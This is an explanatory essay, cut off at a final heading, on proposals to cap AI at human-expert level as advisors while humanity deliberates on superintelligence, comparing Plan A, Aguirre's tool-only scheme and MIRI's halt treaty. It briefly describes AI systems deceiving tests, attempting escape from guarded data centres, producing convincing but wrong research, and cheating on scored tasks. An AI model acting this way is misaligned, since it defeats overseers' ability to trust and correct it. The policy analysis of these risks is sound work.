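# Capping AI at human level as an advisor while humanity decides about superintelligence

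## What it means to cap AI at human level while people deliberate

Under the proposal to cap AI at human level, governments would let AI become about as capable as human experts and agree to stop there. They would consult these systems while people decide whether, and on what terms, to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across virtually all cognitive work. Some people would rather stop earlier and deliberate with more limited software. Others would build superintelligence first because they expect it to handle such questions better than people can.

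Suppose companies in a group of states expect to train, within a year or two, a system that does the work of a good lawyer, economist or virologist. The states have not settled what they think about superintelligence. Some of their citizens want it for the medicine it might bring, some fear that nobody could control it, and most have never considered it. The states must decide whether to allow the next system before they settle that larger question, and forbidding it would mean deliberating with weaker help. But an AI as good as human experts can also do AI research, so allowing it could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capability grows rapidly. If the states allow the system, they would need to agree where development stops and what the system may do in the meantime.

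### The long reflection

The philosophical background is the long reflection, which William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, described in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2018 as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He noted that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was clever and morally serious. People today probably hold some beliefs that are just as bad without knowing which, so MacAskill thinks they should avoid building a civilisation around their present convictions. He imagined a world that first cuts the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Perhaps ten billion people then spend ten thousand years debating what is of value before humanity settles other stars. Humanity may last for billions of years, so he suggested that ten thousand years of debate is like the few minutes' thought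 one would hope a person gives to choosing a career.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In the passages that *What is existential security* collects, Ord divides humanity's task into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the Long Reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists estimates of how long the second phase should last: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in a later interview.

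No government will agree to a million years of philosophy, so the proposals for AI keep the reasoning but shorten the period. They treat a reflection period as any stretch of time that people set aside to work out what humanity should do before it takes irreversible steps. They also put much of the reflection earlier than MacAskill does, on the ground that building superintelligence may itself be irreversible. In MacAskill's version, the reflecting society already has far more intelligence available to it than ours does. In the later interview, which Aird's collection *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) reproduces, he imagines obedient AI systems already running the economy before the deep moral questions come up.

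During the reflection, MacAskill would have AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new and informative moral experiences, while people continue to judge what is right and wrong. At most, people would hand over decisions gradually, maybe over a very long time. He thought that telling very capable systems to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

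Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, whose objections the EA Forum entry summarises, argue that nearly eliminating existential risk would take large and irreversible decisions about global governance, human enhancement and space, which are the decisions that the reflection was supposed to leave open. The same objection applies to capping AI. An agreement strong enough to hold every laboratory in the world to one level of capability would be a major change in how the world is governed, and people would have to make it before they had reflected. Lukas Gloor raises a different worry in a 2018 essay that Aird also quotes. If careful and open-minded people end up in charge of the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. The danger, in his view, is that events pass a point of no return before such people get any say. By that reasoning, the extra time a cap provides is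 useful only to the extent that someone is likely to use it well and the result is likely to bind those with power.

### Three kinds of AI, three sequences

Tool AI is narrow, passive, or both, and pursues no goals of its own over time. Examples include a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that finds and summarises evidence when a person asks. Human-level AI does about as well as human experts across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adopts a definition that requires a system to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a survey of researchers that used a much stronger standard, under which machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human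 workers. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay on AI governance, uses a looser definition than either, requiring a system to do a wide range of the valuable tasks that people do, but not necessarily all of them.

The same essay counts a system as superintelligent if AI of that kind would win a struggle against all of humanity. Between human level and that point is moderately superhuman AI, which can do things no living person could but which people might still be able to contain. This range may be wide, because large companies and governments employ anywhere from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, and outdoing all of humanity together could be much harder than outdoing one expert. A cap at human level would rule out the whole range, which a treaty banning only superintelligence would allow. However, Critch and Krueger argue that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without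 ever reaching human-level intelligence, so the danger may start below the cap.

With these terms the three courses open to the imagined states look like this:

| | Tools only, then decide | Human-level advisors, then decide | Superintelligence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that people have while they reflect | Narrow or passive systems | General systems about as good as experts | Systems far beyond any expert |
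| What it contributes | Searches, forecasts, translations, checks | Arguments, objections, recommendations | Conclusions that people may be unable to check |
| What remains open | Whether to build expert-level AI, and whether to go beyond it | Whether to build superintelligence | How to use superintelligence that already exists |

In the tools-only sequence, the states would forbid the general system and improve the specialised ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to start building AI tools now for establishing facts, striking deals and advising decision-makers. But they propose these tools as preparation for an intelligence explosion, not as a substitute for more capable AI.

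*Four Phases of AGI* sketches a plan similar to the middle sequence. Developers would estimate how capable a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, would have to be to leave humanity in deep trouble. They would build nothing above that level, put strong human-level systems to work below it, and raise the limit as methods of control improved. Because this limit is based on danger rather than on a comparison with people, it would match a cap at human level only if serious danger began just above the level of human experts, which nobody has shown.

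The sequence that starts with superintelligence draws on the view, which MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute, that everything depends on alignment, or getting AI to have the aims its makers intend. On this view, people will lose control for good if they fail at alignment, but if they succeed, they can use superintelligence to solve their other problems, including what to do with the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of those problems. But they argue that others will arrive before it does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

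Their paper also shows why deliberation needs time as well as intelligence. They ask the reader to imagine the last century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They concede that superintelligent advisors might help a good deal, but say that human brains and the schedules of institutions would still limit how fast people could make good decisions.

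The argument is also a problem for the middle sequence, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to begin once AI can stand in for human researchers, which human-level AI can do almost by definition. They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5 times. If developers used both gains to run more copies, the number of AI workers would grow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year, even if no individual system became more capable. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. These figures extrapolate trends from early 2025 that may not last, but they show that the word "cap" is ambiguous. Limiting how capable each system is does not limit how many systems run or how fast they run, and a few years of unrestricted copying could leave people with little of the calm that the cap was meant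 to provide.

### A limit on capability and a limit on role

Suppose a foreign ministry gives an AI system a draft arms-control treaty and decades of inspection records. In its analysis, the system identifies the clause that would let a party cheat, estimates what the other side cares about most and recommends a concession. Diplomats read the analysis, reject half of it and go to the talks themselves. A year later, the ministry authorizes the same system to speak for the state and connects it to the other delegation, and the system negotiates and signs the treaty.

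An AI system that goes from drafting an agreement to signing it has not become more capable. A capability cap, an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become, therefore allows both if the system is below the limit. A role limit, a rule on what AI may do whatever its capability, allows the drafting and forbids the signing. It would also allow a superintelligence to draft, provided that people did the negotiating, although a capability cap would rule that superintelligence out. So a state can have either limit without the other. The full proposal, an AI advisor at human level, needs both. An advisor here is a general AI system that answers, argues and recommends, while people decide and act.

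Governments and campaigners have recently backed one limit or the other. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is a role limit, and it leaves both countries free to make their military AI as capable as they like. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It resembles the two countries' 2024 agreement, described in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to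 rely on whatever the machine recommends. The diplomats in the treaty example could likewise start signing drafts unread, which would formally satisfy the role limit while leaving the decisions to the AI.

A bill before the US Congress takes the other route. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of their proposal, define superintelligence to include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* instead describes it as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Whether the middle sequence would be legal depends on which definition applies. If matching people is enough to trigger the ban, a human-level advisor would be illegal and the law would permit only something close to tools. The advisor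 might be lawful if a system has to surpass people, though the House bill would first pause work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new federal department had set safety rules.

Plan A, the scheme in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, caps AI's capability and leaves its role open. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a limit on the speed of development rather than on AI's capability or role. His outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would give people more time at each step, but it sets no level of capability at which development must stop, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

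### The position at the end of 2026

The best AI systems are now far better than most people in some fields and unreliable in others, so no single point on a scale of human ability describes them. No human-level cap is in force anywhere. Both versions of the American bill, introduced in September, are still in committee, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators have their own bill. President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. In China, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but the article did not call for slowing down, according to jacquesthibs (2026)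 in *Trump on superintelligence*. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September has no means of enforcement or verification.

People who favour different sequences disagree on four questions. The first is whether anyone can define human level precisely enough for an inspector to tell when a system has exceeded it. The second is whether states that agreed on the limit could enforce it against secret projects and companies with a great deal to gain. The third is whether stopping at human level would reduce the danger that an advisor might persuade people of things they should not believe, or help a small group take power. The fourth is how much human-level advisors would add to what people can already do with tools. Someone who wants the advisors needs a favourable answer to all four questions, while a defender of the tools-only sequence can accept that the limit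 is definable and enforceable and still argue that the advisors would add too little or be too dangerous.

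## The case for pausing at human level and using the advisors

People who want human-level advisors argue that a pause is more useful when the AI available during it is more capable. If governments stopped AI development today, human researchers would have only today's software to help them work out how to control superintelligence and what to want from it. If governments stopped it at the level of human experts instead, they could put millions of expert-level systems to work on the same questions. More capable systems might work faster, but people might be unable to contain them or check their work. On this view, developers should build the most capable AI that people can still manage, then stop and have it do most of this research before anyone goes further.

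The argument depends on how much time human-level AI would save, how likely the agreement to pause is to collapse, and how dangerous the AI itself would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would need fifty years to finish the work with present tools and five years with human-level AI, and that the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The agreement then has about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years (0.95⁵⁰) and a 77% chance of lasting five (0.95⁵). Even if human-level AI added a separate 2% risk of disaster each year, the five-year plan would succeed about 70% of the time. But if the yearly chance of collapse were only 0.5% and the yearly risk from the AI were 10%, the fifty-year pause would do better, with a 78% chance of success against 58%.

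The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A is the most detailed version of this proposal, weighs the same two considerations. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's advice to prefer a complete halt, called Plan S, if you expect a deal to be stable and think more capable AI would either help little with safety or be too dangerous. The project recommends Plan A to readers who expect an unstable deal and think more capable AI would be both safe and helpful. It leans towards Plan A because it thinks a halt could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade.

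Pausing late also helps answer a common objection to pausing at all. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have worked out in 2023 about making Mythos safe, years before Anthropic built that model. He said safety research has advanced together with capability, so he expects that to continue without a pause. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that the plan has developers scale quickly to the level of top human experts "and only then pause". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Tabarrok's question is a good argument against a pause in 2023, but it has less force against a pause at human level, when researchers would have very capable systems to study and work with. They would still have to extrapolate from those weaker systems to superintelligence.

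### Plan A's sequence

Plan A appeared in July 2026 as a story about the years to 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The story is a recommendation. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes good decisions in the story because the authors chose to write it that way, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would.

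In the story, AI becomes the main issue in the US presidential election of 2028. The new president chooses to make a deal with China rather than keep racing it, slow down by a few months, sabotage Chinese projects or shut development down. Alexander says the authors think China would plausibly accept. Its leaders share many American worries about the speed of change, and because they are behind, they would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments first stop all new training runs. After long negotiations, they let training resume under common rules that require developers to publish their research. The rules also provide for inspections and for the destruction of new hardware if the deal fails.

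From the early 2030s, today's AI companies train more capable models under a capability ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it. By then the models have reached the level of "top-expert-dominating AI", which Kokotajlo described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* as AI exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession. This is a higher standard than MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of human level, which a system could meet while remaining well short of the best virologist or mathematician.

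In the story, the pause lasts until about 2040, but the condition for going further is confidence that the AIs are aligned. Once people have that confidence, they give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human governments go on making ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says these events come so close together for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs report needing that long to be sure of their work. Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

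In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so the plan delays it by a decade. The pause at human level accounts for about half of that delay. At the default pace, an estimated two months would separate top-expert-dominating AI from superintelligence, but under the plan the gap is roughly five years.

Plan A differs in two ways from a plan to consult human-level advisors and then decide about superintelligence. First, it treats superintelligence as the destination. According to Axios, Plan A holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to be ready, so they would deliberate more about when and on what terms to build it than about whether to. Second, it does not limit AIs to advising people. They also run laboratories and factories and take over most paid work. A state that wanted such a limit would have to add it and give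 up some of the benefits the plan depends on.

Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which 80,000 Hours compares to Russian roulette. Together, these estimates give a chance of between 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85) that the world both follows the plan and escapes catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends it anyway because he thinks that under present conditions humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. These are personal judgements, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against. But someone who accepted them could reasonably support the plan, since a 15% risk is much lower than one above 50%.

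The comparison depends on superintelligence being close. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he would side with the plan's critics if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would lean towards the plan if he were sure that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but he is sure of neither. He proposed that both sides agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz, who believes superintelligence is probably near, liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored many earlier warning signs. He also conceded that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. A ceiling at human level would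 restrict nobody if AI never reached it, although the inspections and chip controls would still be costly.

### What the AIs would do during the pause

Most of the work proposed for the pause is alignment research. Kokotajlo gave several reasons why a few months would not be enough. A capable system with the wrong goals could behave well in tests and reveal the problem only when people could no longer correct it, so researchers cannot rely on trial and error. Developers may also change how they build AI several times between human level and superintelligence, and after some of those changes researchers may have to stop and repeat their training runs. He added that safety features take time as well as money, and compared them to the seat belts and airbags that add to the price of a car.

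He doubts that human researchers working alone could finish even in a decade. He finds it plausible that the work would take a few years if they had the help of a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. Together, these AIs would supply 100 billion researcher-years of thought each calendar year. Alexander expects the project to use tens of billions in total, so on these figures the thinking would take only some months. The rest of the time would go to work that is harder to speed up, including experiments that need a lot of computing power and people's efforts to understand the results.

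Researchers would also have to establish that the AIs were honest, because a dishonest system could produce alignment research that looked right but was wrong. Alexander thinks systems at this level might still be only slightly misaligned, as he thinks today's are, but the plan does not rely on this. At first, developers would keep the AIs in guarded data centres, where other AIs and human staff would watch for attempts to escape or deceive. Researchers would use these partly trusted systems to make the next ones more trustworthy, then use the improved systems to look for a new kind of AI whose behaviour people could understand much better and perhaps prove safe.

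The authors also choose to stop at human level because they think close supervision could contain an AI equal to the best human experts but would fail against a superintelligence. The pause would come too late if supervision stopped working somewhat below the level of top experts. If supervision still worked well above that level, pausing so early would mean giving up some useful help unnecessarily.

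Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the main danger is in the research itself. He expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks honest research would probably conclude that no method resembling present ones can produce a safe superintelligence, and he doubts that people who had spent years and a lot of money on the project would accept that conclusion. He does not consider Plan A hopeless, because a competent and lucky world might notice the warning signs and halt completely. He called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. His objection applies to any plan in which AIs do research that people must judge. Human-level systems have some advantage over superintelligence here because human experts could at least follow their arguments, though the experts might still miss mistakes.

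People would also deliberate about values alongside the technical work, though this is a smaller part of the plan. Alexander describes it as something between research and debate. People would decide whether aligned AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truths on their own. He expects that each country would eventually either give AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then bargain over any conflicts. The superintelligences that arrive after 2040 would solve whatever philosophical problems they could, in consultation with human governments.

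MacAskill's long reflection would require much more of people than Plan A does. Plan A leaves much of moral philosophy until after superintelligence exists, and in that respect it resembles building superintelligence first. Someone who wanted the pause for moral reflection could accept Plan A's cap on AI capability and its timeline but want people to use the time differently.

Alexander says the authors also hope that today's forecasting tools will grow into a wide range of human-level AI advisors that voters, politicians and journalists consult before making decisions. A legislature considering how to support people who had lost their jobs could ask advisors built by rival companies what each bill would do over ten years, and see where the forecasts differed. Alexander admits that the advisors are the authors' answer to the awkward question of why politicians would use the new technology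 to solve old problems when they so often fail to use what they already have.

There is some reason to expect that such advisors would exist by then. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to quickly build strong tools for working out what is true. People's speed of thought would still limit how fast society moves, but Kokotajlo expects assistants that think a hundred times faster to raise the pace.

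However, the advisors would arrive too late for the first and perhaps hardest political decision. In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal several years before AI reaches the level of top experts, so they have much weaker help. Later leaders would have better advice, but they and the public would need good reason to trust it.

### How much a longer pause is worth

MacAskill also supports a pause at human level, but he expects most of its value to come early. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, he considered how much good it would do to stretch out an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. He thinks the value rises at most as fast as the logarithm of the explosion's length.

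If the value V of a pause grows logarithmically with its length T, then V(T) = k ln T for some constant k, and each doubling of the length adds the same amount, k ln 2. Extending a pause from six months to a year therefore adds as much value as extending it from ten years to twenty. The first extension takes six months and the second takes ten years, so each month of the first adds, on average, twenty times as much value as each month of the second.

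MacAskill thinks the true curve flattens even faster than this, because early work on a research problem usually achieves more than later work, and more time adds nothing once the problem is solved. A short delay would also keep people from being taken by surprise.

His view would support a much shorter pause than the one in Plan A. Plan A's default is two months between top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of that time adds the same benefit. Five doublings would extend it to 64 months, or a little over five years, and three would extend it to 16 months. A 16-month pause would therefore capture three-fifths of the benefit of a 64-month pause in a quarter of the time.

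A short pause could also change how developers spend their effort. Suppose that without a pause they would have three months at human level and put 7% of their effort into safety. If a pause gave them two years and they put 70% of their effort into safety, they would do eighty times as much safety work, with eight times as long and ten times the share of effort.

Dai replied that value can grow quite differently if a good future requires people to solve several problems and failure on any one of them would ruin most of it. He suggested comparing a function with its own fourth power:

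f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is f(x). The chance of failure is one half with no pause and halves with every ten years of pause. If four such problems must all be solved and their outcomes are independent, the chance of overall success is f(x)⁴.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Gain over the previous decade | Chance of solving all four | Gain over the previous decade |
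|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.50 | – | 0.06 | – |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

With one problem, the second decade is worth half as much as the first, but with four it is worth slightly more than the first. The value of an additional year rises until the tenth year with four problems, and until the twentieth with eight, before it starts to fall. A government that ended the pause after two or three years because it had little to show for them would be stopping while each additional year was still worth more than the last.

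Dai had two further reasons to think that later years of a pause might be worth more than early ones. The first was that people might become more capable during a long pause. The second was that humanity might at some point understand enough to make a sound decision about AI. The last work before that point would then be very valuable, and a pause that ended just short of it would waste much of the earlier effort.

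The example does not settle the dispute, because MacAskill can question both of its assumptions. The four problems may not be independent. A society wise enough to handle one would probably handle the others better too, so the chance of solving all four would be closer to the chance of solving one. Failing at one problem also might not ruin most of the future. MacAskill preferred to ask how much people could improve the expected outcome, and on that measure solving three of the four problems might be worth a lot.

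The number of problems also matters less than the speed at which people solve them. Even for a single problem, Dai's function is far from logarithmic over short periods. Extending a pause from six months to a year raises f by 1.6 percentage points, while extending it from ten years to twenty raises it by 12.5. This is because Dai assumes the chance of failure takes ten years to halve. If it halved every year instead, even with four problems the step from six months to a year would add 14 points, and the step from ten years to twenty would add about 0.2. MacAskill's conclusion about those two steps would then hold easily.

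Which of the two is right could therefore depend on the advisors, because good ones would shorten the time each problem takes. Under Dai's assumptions, a five-year pause without them gives a 17% chance of solving all four problems. If they made all of the work five times faster, the same pause would achieve what otherwise takes twenty-five years, and the chance would be 69%. This is perhaps the best argument for pausing at human level and not earlier, but the fivefold figure is only a supposition. Dai thought it plausible that AI would speed up philosophy and strategy even more than science, since philosophers do not have to wait for experiments. He also warned that people can assess progress in philosophy only by their own judgement, and that it may be easier for AIs to produce work that satisfies human judges than work that is correct. In that case people would believe the work was going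 five times faster when it was not.

If MacAskill is right, governments should concentrate on securing the first year or two at human level, which would also be much easier to negotiate than a pause of decades. If Dai is right and the advisors help only a little, a pause of a year or two would leave most of the risk in place, so an agreement would need to last for decades or be easy to renew.

Plan A proposes a length between these, mainly because an agreement probably wouldn't survive much longer. Alexander cites the arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia, which lapsed after a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which by his account lasted barely two years. He also reports Plan A's estimate that a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to secretly bring about an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, better chips and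 algorithms would keep reducing the amount of hardware needed, and the world would still face other risks that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario proposed restricting the supply of computing power much more tightly, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

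These limits are hard to reconcile with the promise to extend the pause until alignment is solved. If researchers still had no solution in 2050, governments would have to choose between building a superintelligence they could not trust and relying on an agreement that, according to the plan, would probably fail.

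## The case for stopping before human level

Plan A would let AI reach the level of the best human experts before development pauses. Other people who want humanity to deliberate before it builds superintelligence would stop sooner. Some would freeze AI at roughly its present level, while others would keep building tools but nothing that combines an expert's abilities with the freedom to act alone. Both groups would give up some of the help human-level AI might provide, because they doubt that developers could reach that level safely or that anyone could make them stop there.

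### Tools without autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) bases his limit in *Keep the Future Human* on the kind of AI people build. He considers the phrase "human-level AI" problematic because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, so he describes systems by three properties instead: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Such a system could replace human workers entirely, and he thinks nobody could control one that was much better than people. He wants governments to forbid AGI.

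Systems with only one of the properties worry him least. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he would permit them if people made a major effort to manage them. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says that "smart and general passive 'oracles'", which answer questions without acting, can be very useful, as can general systems at human but not superhuman level. The first three examples below are his, and the last two apply his scheme to an advisor and an AI scientist.

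| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Under Aguirre's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low | Permitted |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low | Permitted |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Low | Low | High | Permitted |
| Expert-level advisor that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Permitted with great care |
| Expert-level AI that runs a laboratory on its own | High | High | High | Forbidden |

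A human-level advisor that cannot act would probably be legal under a scheme meant to keep AI a tool. Many of Plan A's AIs would be illegal, because they would run laboratories and factories themselves. Aguirre disagrees with Plan A mostly about what AI may do on its own, and less about how much it may know.

However, people can easily add autonomy to a system that lacks it. A company could connect the advisor to a program that carries out its recommendations, reports the results and prompts it for the next step. Aguirre responds with a demanding standard of control, under which people must take part in what a system does and keep the important decisions for themselves. If a system does act alone, its makers must state the probability that it will fail and justify the figure. He hopes engineers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a person can always switch a system off, but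 so far they can prove only simple properties of short programs.

A passive advisor could also help people build a more capable model, because engineers could ask it how to train one and carry out the answer themselves. Limiting the advisor's autonomy does not prevent this, which is one reason Aguirre would also cap the computing power that developers may use.

He is more cautious about powerful tools than the three-property scheme suggests. In March 2025 he wrote that society can probably manage them as long as they remain comparable to the best systems of that time. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a passive system as good as human experts in every field would be more capable still. He also finds it hard to see how more powerful systems would help people manage the risks, unless people put those systems in charge and hoped for the best. So he would permit a human-level advisor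 in principle, but he gives little reason to expect that society could cope with one.

Aguirre expects humanity to lose little by stopping at tools. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and medical researchers, so it can give them better software instead of building artificial ones. He acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real loss. But humanity could still build AGI after waiting, and it could not go back if it built AGI and lost control. He thinks almost everyone would still receive the benefits eventually. That is plausible if the wait lasts ten years, but over fifty years many people now alive would die before the cures arrived.

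In the meantime, he wants AI to help people reason and cooperate. For example, AI could trace a claim back to the data behind it, and assistants with a legal duty of loyalty could put their users' interests above those of the companies that supply them. If people later want systems that are less like tools, he says, humanity as a whole should make that decision.

### Halting at present systems

The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the institute where Soares works, would limit capability itself and set the limit lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable. The team wants the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research and so start an intelligence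 explosion. People could keep using current applications, but the coalition would restrict the scale of new training and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence.

An expert-level advisor would probably be illegal under this agreement even if it only answered questions. If it knew machine learning as well as the best researchers, it could do most of the thinking in AI research, and people would only have to implement its ideas.

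The team believes that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and it points to easier problems they have not solved. Users can still trick the best models into giving answers that developers tried to prevent. Models also lie to users and cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The team expects much harder problems to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. It would keep the halt in place until researchers had solved alignment, which could take decades.

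Scher and colleagues concede that the world would miss out on useful AI, that industry and investors would lose money, and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though fewer than they expect on the present course. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as nuclear accidents.

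A halt would also leave alignment researchers with only existing AI systems to study and to use as assistants. How much they would lose depends on when the halt begins. The team drafted its agreement in 2025, and a halt today would preserve much more capable systems than a halt then. With each year of delay, a halt becomes more like stopping at human level.

### Whether a later pause would be harder

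In mid-2026, Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, published a short case for pausing as soon as possible. Many people had told her they favoured a pause, but not yet. Some wanted to wait until the last safe moment so that researchers would have the best possible AI to work with. She replied that nobody can halt development at a chosen instant, because arranging a halt takes time, during which AI would keep becoming more dangerous.

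Others assumed the world will tolerate only so much pausing and wanted to save it for when it matters. Grace thinks an early pause would make a later one more likely, because governments would have built the machinery and everyone would have seen that it works. She doubts that the public would turn against safety measures if a pause ended without any visible danger. She thinks people already dislike AI but believe they have no power over it, and that a pause would show them they do. She also disagrees that current models are harmless, arguing that some seem dangerous to a degree nobody can measure and that waiting until everyone is sure would mean starting very late.

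One reader doubted that practice always helps, suggesting that many people became less willing to accept measures against a pandemic after the restrictions of 2020. Another pointed out that the US government had just imposed controls on a new model, and thought the government could halt the main American laboratories very quickly if officials were frightened enough. But blocking a model's release does not stop the company from developing the next one, and an agreement with China would take much longer.

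In July 2026, the writer Michael Dickens argued that a pause at human level would be harder to achieve than an early one. AI that can do expert work would be worth a great deal of money, so companies would lobby harder against stopping. Society might also have changed too much for a plan made beforehand to still fit. Plan A itself predicts enormous changes. Economic growth would roughly double every year even during the slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

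Dickens also expects human-level AI to speed up capability research more than safety research. AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results, and developers can easily measure whether a model has become more capable. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the last months before a pause for safety work. It matters less once a pause is in force, since honest developers would have stopped improving their models, but human-level AI would still help anyone who was cheating. A project that once needed a team of specialists might need only one person and a good model, which would make it harder for inspectors to detect.

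Dickens also doubts that the more careful developers, if they stayed ahead, would pause at the last minute to spend their lead on safety work, as some people want. A company that paused alone would accept a certain loss of profit to avoid an uncertain disaster, which a rival might cause anyway. The lead might also be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

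These arguments are strongest against a plan to do nothing until AI reaches human level. Under Plan A, governments make their deal years earlier and begin by stopping all new training, which is much of what Grace wants. But they then let AI advance under a rising ceiling, and must eventually refuse to raise it further, when the profits from continuing would be much larger. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that stopping late could itself be dangerous, because by then a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week.

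Dickens also gives an argument against his own view. The public already dislikes AI, and if it takes people's jobs, they may dislike it enough to outweigh the money opposing a pause. A government that could not get a pause through its legislature today might then do so easily. He hopes this happens, but he does not think it is a reason to delay trying for a pause.

### When Plan A's authors would prefer a full stop

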